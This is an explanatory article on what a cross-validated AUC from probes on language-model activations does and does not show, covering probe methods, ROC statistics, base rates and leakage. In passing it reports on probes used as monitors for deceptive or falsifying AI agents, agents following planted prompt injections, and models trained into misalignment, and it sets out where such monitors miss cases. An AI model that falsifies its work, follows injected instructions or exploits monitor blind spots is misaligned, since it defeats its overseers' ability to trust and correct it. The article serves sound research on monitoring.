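# Cross-validated classifiers on hidden activations: what a high AUC does and does not show about a mechanism

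## Hidden activations, probes and the claims built on them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or whether an answer is a lie. The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers studying language models usually report a probe's AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They often compute the AUC by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the others. Scores above 0.9 are common. Such a score can easily lead researchers to claim they have found an internal signature of deception or hallucination, meaning a measurable pattern inside the model that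 is supposed to mark that state.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for one token can pick up something about earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network of its own) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, where they might have replaced it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the computation at layer $\ell$ as

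$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a normalisation step. Here $h_0$ stands for the embeddings. Substituting each layer's equation into the next shows that $h_\ell$ equals the embeddings plus everything that layers 1 to $\ell$ have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its width $d$ ranges from hundreds of numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

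A hidden activation is the vector of $d$ numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one token position. In a typical language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its activation depends only on those tokens. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the weight matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, which are weighted combinations of all $d$ numbers.

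### From activations to a table

A classifier needs a table with one row per example. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) gives typical sizes. Each dataset had 400 items, most of them a question joined to an answer that the benchmark had labelled truthful or hallucinated. Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models in the study, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. If the embeddings count as another layer, one run over the 400 items yields an array of 400 × 33 × 4,096 numbers. Each layer therefore supplies a table of 400 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column for the label. One probe is trained on each of the 33 tables, and Aiersilan reported the best of them. For Llama, the best probe was at layer 13, 15 or 17 on the three natural-language datasets.

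An item has many tokens, though, and the table has room for one vector per item. Reducing the many to one is called pooling. The commonest choice is to keep the activation at the last token, where attention has had the chance to gather information from everything before it. The main alternative is to average over tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define the mean-pooled linear probe by averaging the scores of the single tokens:

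$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j = w^\top \bar{x},$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ is a vector of weights. The right-hand side shows that averaging the scores and scoring the average vector come to the same thing. It also shows a weakness. If 10 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 are harmful and each scores 5 points above the rest, the mean rises by 0.005. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and built a version that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens.

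The choice of token can change what information the activations contain. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recorded activations at the full stop ending each true or false statement. When they used the last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes followed that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models about famous, obscure and invented people and places. Activations at the last token of the name separated the groups slightly better than those at the end of the prompt, but Brzezinka used the end of the prompt for all the main results. Activations at the name might be unusual merely because the name's tokens are rare.

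### Three simple probes

Example $i$ has activation $x_i$ and label $y_i$, which is 1 or 0. A linear probe gives each example the score $w^\top x_i + b$. The vector $w$ is the probe direction, and examples that score zero lie on a flat surface perpendicular to it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so $b$ doesn't affect it. The three usual probes compute $w$ in different ways.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable:

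$$\min_{w,b}\; -\sum_i \Big[ y_i \log \sigma(w^\top x_i + b) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(w^\top x_i + b)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the weights can usually grow without limit when the table has ten times as many columns as rows.

The difference of class means involves no optimisation at all. It takes the average activation of each class and subtracts:

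$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_- .$$

Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe and found it about as accurate as logistic regression. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) uses the same two methods to extract a truthfulness direction.

Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference and corrects it for the spread of the data:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means. Take two uncorrelated coordinates, each with a gap of 1 between the class means, and let the variance within each class be 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The difference of means weights them equally. Discriminant analysis gives them weights of 1 and 0.25, because a gap of 1 is less informative where the examples scatter more. With 400 rows and 4,096 columns $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and practitioners typically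 add a small constant to its diagonal to get one.

More flexible classifiers often do little better than linear probes. Aiersilan also trained small neural networks on the same activations, and their AUC was within about 0.01 of the linear probe's in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### Classifiers on a few scalar metrics

A different approach is to compute one number from the activations and use that number as the score. Brzezinka took the vector $a$ of neuron activations inside an MLP, converted it to shares $p_i = a_i^2 / \sum_j a_j^2$, and computed two such scalar metrics:

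$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy $S$ both measure how concentrated the activity is. If $k$ neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, IPR is $1/k$ and $S$ is $\log k$. Neither depends on which neurons are active, so shuffling the neurons would leave both unchanged but would change the score of a full-vector probe.

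Other metrics come from attention. Aiersilan computed the entropy of the attention weights at the last token, which is high when the weights are spread over many earlier tokens. Researchers can also combine several metrics in a table of, say, 400 rows and five columns and train a classifier on it. The table below compares single metrics with full-vector probes on the same data.

| Study and contrast | Model | Scalar metric | AUC, scalar metric | AUC, full-vector probe |
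|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brzezinka: famous v. invented athletes | Bielik 1.5B | entropy of MLP activations | 0.946 | 0.991 |
| Brzezinka: famous v. invented athletes | Bielik 11B | IPR of MLP activations | 0.972 | 0.997 |
| Aiersilan: answers with a supporting passage | Llama-3.1-8B | attention entropy | 0.941 | 0.998 |
| Aiersilan: answers to trick questions, no passage | Llama-3.1-8B | attention entropy | 0.603 | 0.914 |

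The scalar metric performs worse than the probe in every row, as expected, since the probe has thousands of adjustable weights and the metric has none. But the metric gives a description in words, such as "activity is more concentrated for one group of names", which someone can check in another model, whereas a list of 4,096 weights doesn't describe anything. Such a description can still be narrow. In the last row, attention entropy did well when the prompt included a passage of evidence but was little better than guessing when it didn't.

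### Where probing came from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a study of image recognition, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. On a standard image network, the error of the probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Alain and Bengio noted that no layer can add information about the image that was absent from the layer below, but the information can become easier for a linear classifier to use. They also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training. Its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, which shows that a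 property can become easier to decode even in a network that has learned nothing.

Belinkov's review describes the general scheme, in which a model $f$ is trained for one task and a separate classifier $g$ predicts some property from the representations inside $f$. Training $g$ does not use the output $f$ produces from those representations, and most of the difficulty in interpreting probes stems from this.

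Probes are now also used in practice. Google DeepMind runs them in its user-facing Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár et al.). In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses linear classifiers to compare how models trained on harmful advice represent their harmful behaviour and their self-assessments.

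### Four claims

Discussions of a high AUC often run four claims together:

1. The classes are separable in this dataset.
2. The activations carry the property that the researcher has named.
3. The same signature occurs across models.
4. The model uses the signature to produce its behaviour.

An AUC is direct evidence about only one item in the list, separability. Aiersilan's linear probes had AUCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on held-out items, which is evidence that truthful and hallucinated answers in those four datasets produce different activations.

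Identifying the difference a classifier has detected takes further evidence, because its labels are only zeros and ones, and any property that varies with them can produce the score. A confound is a property of this kind that isn't the one the researcher has in mind. Marks and Tegmark measured one. Among simple statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. A probe trained only on those statements could do well by detecting likely wording. When "not" is inserted into each statement, the correlation becomes −0.63, so a probe that relied on wording would tend to classify true statements as false and false ones as true.

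Brzezinka's results show that a probe can separate two groups very well without detecting the property it is named for. A probe on the smallest Bielik model separated famous from invented athletes with an AUC of 0.991. But the same model gave fully correct answers for none of the 42 famous athletes under a strict judge, and for 6 under a lenient one. Its activations carried something like familiarity with a name, which did not guarantee a correct answer. The high AUC therefore does not show that the probe detects hallucinations, even though invented names are where models make things up.

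The claim about other models is hard to test. A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, cannot be applied directly to Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584. Even when the widths match, separately trained models have no reason to use the same coordinates. High AUCs in three models therefore mean only that three different probes each found some separation. Weckauff and colleagues have more direct evidence. Classifiers trained on one of their models worked well on the others, which they interpreted as a sign of common representations. But all of these models were further-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, so the result supports a signature that survives further training and doesn't show whether an unrelated model would share it.

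To say that a model uses the signature is to make a claim about mechanism, meaning the components and steps inside the model that causally produce a behaviour. This is close to the definition that Barez and colleagues give, and they list causal claims among the inappropriate uses of probing alone. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a probe can pick up information that no later step depends on. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* is an extreme case because Gemini produced the agent runs, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. Such a probe can be a good monitor, but it cannot show how Gemini came to falsify anything. To find out whether a model uses a signature, researchers have to change the activations during a run and observe the effect on behaviour.

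An invented example shows how much the four claims can differ. A researcher asks a model 100 factual questions twice, once telling it to answer honestly and once telling it to lie. The honest answers are single words, such as "Paris", while the lies happen to be whole sentences, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." The researcher takes the layer 15 activation at the last token of each answer, trains a logistic regression, and gets an AUC of 1.00 on held-out questions. The classes are separable, and another hundred questions asked the same way would give the same result.

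The researcher then asks for full sentences under both instructions and trains a new probe at the same place, which gets an AUC of 0.50. The activations there carried no information about lying, and the original probe was detecting the full stop. A second model writes full sentences under either instruction, and no probe on its activations does better than chance, so there is no shared signature either. When the researcher erases the probe direction at the last token in the first model, the model lies as often as before. This is expected, because the model has already written "Lyon" by the time it computes an activation at the full stop.

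## What AUC measures and leaves out

AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one lie and one honest answer, in which the lie scores higher. A tie counts as half. In the invented example, the AUC was 1.00 because every lie scored higher than every honest answer. Most results are less clear-cut. Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lies at 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all three honest answers, and the lie at 0.4 outscores two. The lie therefore scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

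The name "area under the curve" comes from a graph. Anyone who wants to make decisions with a probe has to pick a threshold and flag everything above it. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of positives above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives above it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first against the second for every possible threshold. For the six answers, lowering the threshold past one score at a time gives these points:

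| Threshold just below | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The curve has height 2/3 while the false positive rate goes from 0 to 1/3, and height 1 after that. The area is 2/3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 8/9, the same number as before. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists and pointed out that it holds for score distributions of any shape.

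### AUCs below 0.5

Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the order of every pair, so an AUC of $A$ becomes $1-A$. An AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1. If attention entropy has an AUC of 0.1 for hallucinations, entropy is usually lower in hallucinated answers, and negated entropy would detect them with an AUC of 0.9. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports an "effective AUROC", the larger of $A$ and $1-A$, so that scores with no natural sign can be compared with the rest.

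Training fixes a probe's sign. If the probe has an AUC of 0.1 on new data, the activations still separate the classes there, but in the opposite direction to the one the probe learned, so anyone relying on it would flag mostly the wrong examples.

A score can carry information about the classes even when its AUC is 0.5. Suppose two positives score −3 and 3 while two negatives score −1 and 1. The positive scores higher in half of the positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.5, yet distance from zero separates the classes perfectly. This matters most for scalar metrics, which researchers often use without transforming them.

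### Two normal distributions

A simple model connects AUC to the distance between the classes. Let the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and let $d$ be the difference between the two means, measured in standard deviations. Take one score from each class and subtract the negative from the positive. The result has mean $d$ and, because variances add, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The chance that it is above zero is

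$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

The same model gives the detection rate at any false positive rate. In this model, the negatives' scores are normally distributed, so a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags 1% of negatives and a share $\Phi(d-2.33)$ of positives.

| $d$ | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
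|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 0.856 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 99.6% |

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, checked the formula on the records of 9,298 heart attack patients. Age alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.759, and the formula gave 0.760 using the average of the two classes' variances. In their simulations, the formula was very accurate up to an AUC of 0.8 or 0.9 but less accurate above that, where many probe results lie.

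### What a ranking leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the six scores in the first example could become 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 without changing it. As probabilities of lying, the new scores would be terrible, because every honest answer gets at least 0.94. Austin and Steyerberg distinguish discrimination, the ability to tell the classes apart, from calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed outcomes. AUC measures only discrimination. It also doesn't measure how far apart the two classes' scores are, so a probe that gives every lie 0.51 and every honest answer 0.49 has the same AUC as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

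AUC also averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. A detector that ranks half of the positives above everything else but can't distinguish the other half from negatives has an AUC of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. A second detector that ranks half of the negatives below everything else but can't distinguish the other half from positives has the same AUC. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the first detects about 50% of positives and the second detects 2%.

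Llorente-Saguer's results show how much this matters for probes. For each of 12 small models from four families, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and tested them on other prompts, including some from datasets not used for fitting. One method took the difference of class means, another adjusted that direction to maximise a smooth version of AUC (Soft-AUC), and a third scored prompts by the angle between their activations and a fitted direction. The table gives averages over the models, along with results for ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters. The last column gives the value expected from the AUROC alone under the equal-variance normal model.

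| Method (Llorente-Saguer) | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-AUC | 0.982 | 79.7% | 74% |
| Mean difference | 0.975 | 70.6% | 67% |
| Angle | 0.962 | 60.7% | 57% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% | 44% |

The first two methods differ by 0.007 in AUROC and by 0.091 in detection rate, 13 times as much. Llorente-Saguer summarises the finding as a detection-rate gap more than ten times the AUROC gap among supervised methods whose AUROCs all exceed 0.96. That holds for this pair, but the ratio between Soft-AUC and the angle method is 9.5, and the angle method's AUROC fell to 0.902 on one model. The normal model predicts most of this effect, because a small change in AUC near 1 goes with a large change in the tail. ShieldGemma is more worrying because its detection rate is 14 points below the prediction. It did worst when the harmless prompts superficially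 resembled harmful ones.

Detection rates at low false positive rates are harder to measure than AUC. Llorente-Saguer's test set had 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the seven or eight that scored highest. For the mean-difference probe on the base version of Qwen2.5, the 95% interval was 0.966 to 0.980 for AUC but 0.495 to 0.763 for the detection rate at that threshold.

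In practice, someone has to set the threshold before seeing the test data. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, did this for several monitors. One, for high-stakes prompts, reached an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of positives at a threshold meant to keep false alarms under 5%. It missed some of the positives because the threshold was conservative. With only 69 negatives to set it, Gao had to use their highest score, which only 0.7% of test negatives exceeded.

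Another of Gao's monitors predicted whether an AI agent would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC over single runs was 0.922. Gao then grouped the runs into cases, each with up to ten attempts at one task, and allowed false alarms in 5% of cases. The monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which an attempt went wrong. Grouping makes detection harder because it requires a higher threshold. A threshold that flags 5% of safe runs would flag $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of cases made up of ten independent safe runs.

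A classifier can become more useful while its AUC falls. When Gao trained a predictor of refusals for false positive rates under 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection within that limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. This was an exploratory result on test data that Gao had already examined, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse.

### Base rates

The two rates on a ROC curve are each computed within one class, so AUC doesn't depend on how common positives are. The share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, does. If a fraction $\pi$ of examples are positive,

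$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

If a probe detects 90% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 prompts it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, 99% of the same probe's flags would be correct. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector of AI-generated images with the same two rates. When one image in 100 is synthetic, about 48% of its flags are correct.

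Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculated precision for detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls. If 2% of sessions were attacked, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, at a threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. Changing only the proportion of difficult harmless sessions moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117.

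If one input in 1,000 is positive, a probe that detects 90% of positives needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half its alarms to be correct. Small datasets can't establish a rate that low. If a threshold has a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that $m$ independent negatives all score below it is $0.99^m$, which drops under 5% only when $m$ reaches 299. Gao uses the same reasoning to show that certifying a 5% rate takes at least 59 negatives. Certifying a 0.1% rate takes 2,995, but a balanced dataset of 400 items has only 200.

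### The standard error of an AUC

An AUC from a finite sample is itself an estimate. Hanley and McNeil give its standard error for $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+n_-}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. These terms are needed because positive-negative pairs aren't independent, so one badly scored example puts many of them in the wrong order. Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

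With 50 examples per class and an AUC of 0.90, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853. The numerator is 0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426, or about 2.58. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.032. An approximate 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.84 to 0.96, which corresponds to $d$ between 1.4 and 2.5 in the normal model. Quadrupling the data to 200 examples per class halves the standard error to 0.016.

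At an AUC of 0.99 with 50 examples per class, the standard error is 0.010, so the usual interval of two standard errors either way extends past 1. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that estimates near 1 are skewed towards 0.5, so an asymmetric interval is better. The standard error formula also treats the probe as fixed, whereas researchers who cross-validate usually average the AUC over several folds, each with its own probe.

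Comparing two AUCs takes more data than estimating one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a study needs 457 examples of each class for each curve to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.975. That figure assumes separate examples for the two curves. Classifiers on two layers of one model can be scored on the same examples, and a paired test then needs fewer.

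### Why so many scores are close to 1

When activations have many dimensions, a probe can reach a near-perfect AUC by combining many weak differences between the classes. Suppose the class means differ by 0.1 standard deviations on each of 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates. A single coordinate has an AUC of 0.53. The best weighted sum of all of them separates the class means by $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} = 3.2$ standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 0.99. The gain is usually smaller in practice because real activations are correlated and a probe has to estimate its weights from limited data.

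Researchers also tend to choose contrasts that are easy to detect. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied probes for demographic attributes in six models, using pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". AUC was about 1.0 throughout, although the estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40 standard deviations. At $d=8$, the normal formula gives an AUC within one part in 100 million of 1. A test with 200 examples per class has 40,000 pairs, so it would almost certainly give an AUC of 1.000 at both $d=8$ and $d=40$.

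Hai and Li also worked out what happens if only a fraction $\alpha$ of texts contain a demographic marker and the rest lie halfway between the two classes:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

The three terms cover pairs with two, one and no marked texts. When neither text is marked, the ranking is no better than chance. With $d=8$ and markers in 30% of texts, the best possible AUC is 0.75. The model and the distance between its representations of "he" and "she" haven't changed.

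Easy examples can hide differences between probes. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared safety probes on nine models and noted that obvious cases dominate the average AUROC. Their probe combining all layers beat the best single-layer probe by only 0.014 in AUROC, but by 7.9 percentage points in detection rate at a 3% false positive rate. Both probes' AUROC fell by about 0.07 on three harder benchmarks.

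When AUC is close to 1 at many layers, it is hard to tell which layer matters. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, the projection-based probes exceeded an AUC of 0.92 from the early layers onward and then stayed near 1, so the layer with the highest AUC is weak evidence of where a model recognises harm. In Qwen2.5, the same probes fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, a drop large enough to need an explanation. When layers tie near 1, researchers can compare them by the ratio of the distance between class means to the spread within each class, because this ratio has no upper limit. Aiersilan plotted it for hallucination probes, including those on a synthetic benchmark where AUC levelled off at about 1.000. The ratio rose through the early layers and flattened at roughly the depth where AUC peaked, so even the ratio did little to distinguish among the later layers.

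## How stratified cross-validation works and when it leaks

A probe with more weights than training examples can usually separate its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its AUC is informative only on examples not used in training. Researchers with a few hundred labelled activations rarely have enough data to set aside a large test set, so most probe studies use cross-validation, in which each example is used as test data in turn. The AUC can still be far too high if information about the test examples reaches the probe during training. Researchers call this leakage, and stratification, the most common refinement of cross-validation, does not prevent it.

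### Five folds, step by step

Take 100 activations from one layer, 50 from lies and 50 from honest answers. Stratified five-fold cross-validation goes like this:

1. Shuffle the lies and deal them into five groups of ten. Do the same with the honest answers, and join the groups into five folds of 20. The folds are stratified because each has the same proportion of lies as the whole dataset.
2. Set fold 1 aside. Compute the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate over the other 80 rows, and use these numbers to scale all 100.
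3. Fit the probe to the 80 scaled training rows.
4. Score the 20 rows of fold 1 and compute their AUC from the 10 × 10 = 100 pairs.
5. Repeat for each of the other folds, scaling and fitting from scratch every time.

Five-fold cross-validation produces five probes and five AUCs, say 0.93, 0.88, 0.96, 0.85 and 0.91, with a mean of 0.906. A researcher who wants a probe to use afterwards will normally train a sixth one on all 100 rows.

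Stratification matters most when one class is rare. If 100 rows containing 10 lies were split at random into five equal folds, at least one fold would have no lies about 43% of the time, and its AUC would be undefined.

The scaling in step 2 ignores fold 1 because those rows stand in for data that the researcher doesn't have yet. Computing the means from all 100 rows is technically leakage, but it usually changes little, since scaling doesn't use the labels. Preprocessing that does use them can badly inflate the AUC. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates of pure noise, and a researcher keeps the ten with the largest gaps between lies and honest answers, measured on all 100 rows. By chance alone, those ten gaps will average about 0.66 standard deviations. They tend to appear in the test folds too, because the researcher used the test rows to choose the coordinates. A probe on the ten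 coordinates will get a cross-validated AUC of about 0.9, when the right answer is 0.5. Choosing the coordinates afresh within each set of 80 training rows brings the expected AUC back to 0.5. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) recount in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* that biologists met this problem early, because their tables of gene activity also have thousands of columns and few rows.

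### Averaging the folds or pooling the scores

One way to get a single AUC from five folds is to average the five AUCs, as above. The other is to pool all 100 scores into one ranking and compute its AUC. Averaging uses 500 pairs and pooling uses 50 × 50 = 2,500, but the extra 2,000 pairs all compare scores from different probes, which may not share a scale.

Suppose the probe for one fold gives a lie 5 and an honest answer 4, while the probe for another gives a lie 2 and an honest answer 1. Each fold has an AUC of 1, but the pooled AUC is 3/4 because the lie that scored 2 ranks below the honest answer that scored 4. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz report a text classification case with 38 positives and four folds. The fold AUCs were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, which average 92%, but the pooled AUC was only 80%. They also found that one popular software package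 pooled the scores in one interface and averaged the AUCs in another, so two researchers could get different answers from the same data without knowing why.

Pooling can push the AUC below chance. The extreme case is leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single example and pooling is the only option. Suppose the activations carry no information, so the best a classifier can do is output the share of lies in its training data. If the test example is a lie, 49 of the other 99 examples are lies, so its score is 0.495. If it is an honest answer, 50 of the other 99 are lies, so its score is 0.505. Every lie then scores below every honest answer, and the pooled AUC is 0. Parker and colleagues found milder versions of this effect with ten folds, where the pooled AUC on random data could fall below 0.3. Stratified folds can also produce it if the classes don't divide evenly among them.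 Parker and colleagues and Forman and Scholz all recommend averaging the AUC across folds instead.

### What the score estimates

Weckauff and colleagues used a typical protocol to study models that had learned harmful behaviour from narrow training data. At every eighth layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and trained two logistic regression probes, one to tell harmful responses from harmless ones and one to tell whether a model had described itself as misaligned. They reported the mean AUC across five stratified folds. The harm probes scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and the self-description probes scored above 0.9 from layer 8 onward.

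A layer was included only if every fold had at least five examples of each class, which is a small number for estimating an AUC. A fold with exactly five of each has 25 pairs, so its AUC changes in steps of 0.04 (or 0.02 if there are ties). More examples in the larger class make the steps finer, but each of the five examples in the smaller class still accounts for a fifth of the pairs. If one of them drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the fold's AUC falls by 0.2.

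A cross-validated AUC estimates how well probes of this kind would perform on new examples collected in the same way, with the same model, sort of prompts, labelling rule and mix of easy and hard cases. Data collected differently need a separate test. Because the estimate comes from probes trained on 80 examples, it tends to slightly underestimate the AUC of a probe trained on all 100.

The estimate is also an average over training sets that the researcher might have drawn. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved this in *Cross-validation* for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. They showed that, for a given set of inputs, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the data. If a sample happens to yield an unusually good model, the cross-validated score doesn't reflect that. The theorem doesn't cover logistic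 regression, though Bates and colleagues cite earlier work that noticed the same weak relationship between the two errors more generally.

### Why the spread across folds is not a standard error

Weckauff and colleagues reported the harm probes' AUCs with a standard deviation across folds, as many papers do. Dividing this by the square root of five does not give a correct standard error, because the five AUCs are not independent. Any two of the five training sets share 60 of their 80 rows, and each test fold is training data for the other four probes. For the five invented AUCs above, the standard deviation is 0.043, and this incorrect standard error would be 0.019.

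Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what the overlap does to an average of per-example errors, such as an error rate. With $n$ examples in folds of size $m$, the variance of the cross-validated average is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error on one example, $\omega$ is the covariance between the errors on two examples in the same fold, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between errors in different folds. For 100 examples in five folds, the variance is $0.01\sigma^2 + 0.19\omega + 0.80\gamma$. The textbook standard error includes only the $\sigma^2$ term. If both covariances are 2% of $\sigma^2$, the true variance is $0.0298\sigma^2$, about three times the textbook value.

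No formula that uses only the errors from a single run of cross-validation can correct this for every distribution of the data. Apart from constants, the only useful quantities are the average squared error, the average product of two errors in the same fold and the average product of two errors in different folds. Their expected values are $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, $\omega+\mu^2$ and $\gamma+\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean error. To match the $\sigma^2$, $\omega$ and $\gamma$ terms in the true variance, an estimator must weight these averages by $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. These weights add up to 1, which leaves an extra $\mu^2$ that would cancel only if they added up to 0.

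AUC is not an average over single examples, but the same difficulty arises with fold scores of any kind. Let each fold's AUC have variance $v$, and let any two of them have correlation $\rho$. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, point out that the variance observed across folds is then, on average, only $v(1-\rho)$. The correlation makes the folds look more alike than they would if they were independent, and it also makes their mean less reliable. With $K$ folds, the true variance of the mean exceeds the naive estimate by a factor of

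$$\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With five folds and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.25, so the real standard error is 1.5 times the naive one. The five AUCs don't determine $\rho$, because an observed variance of 0.0016 could come from independent folds with $v = 0.0016$ or from correlated folds with $v = 0.002$ and $\rho = 0.2$.

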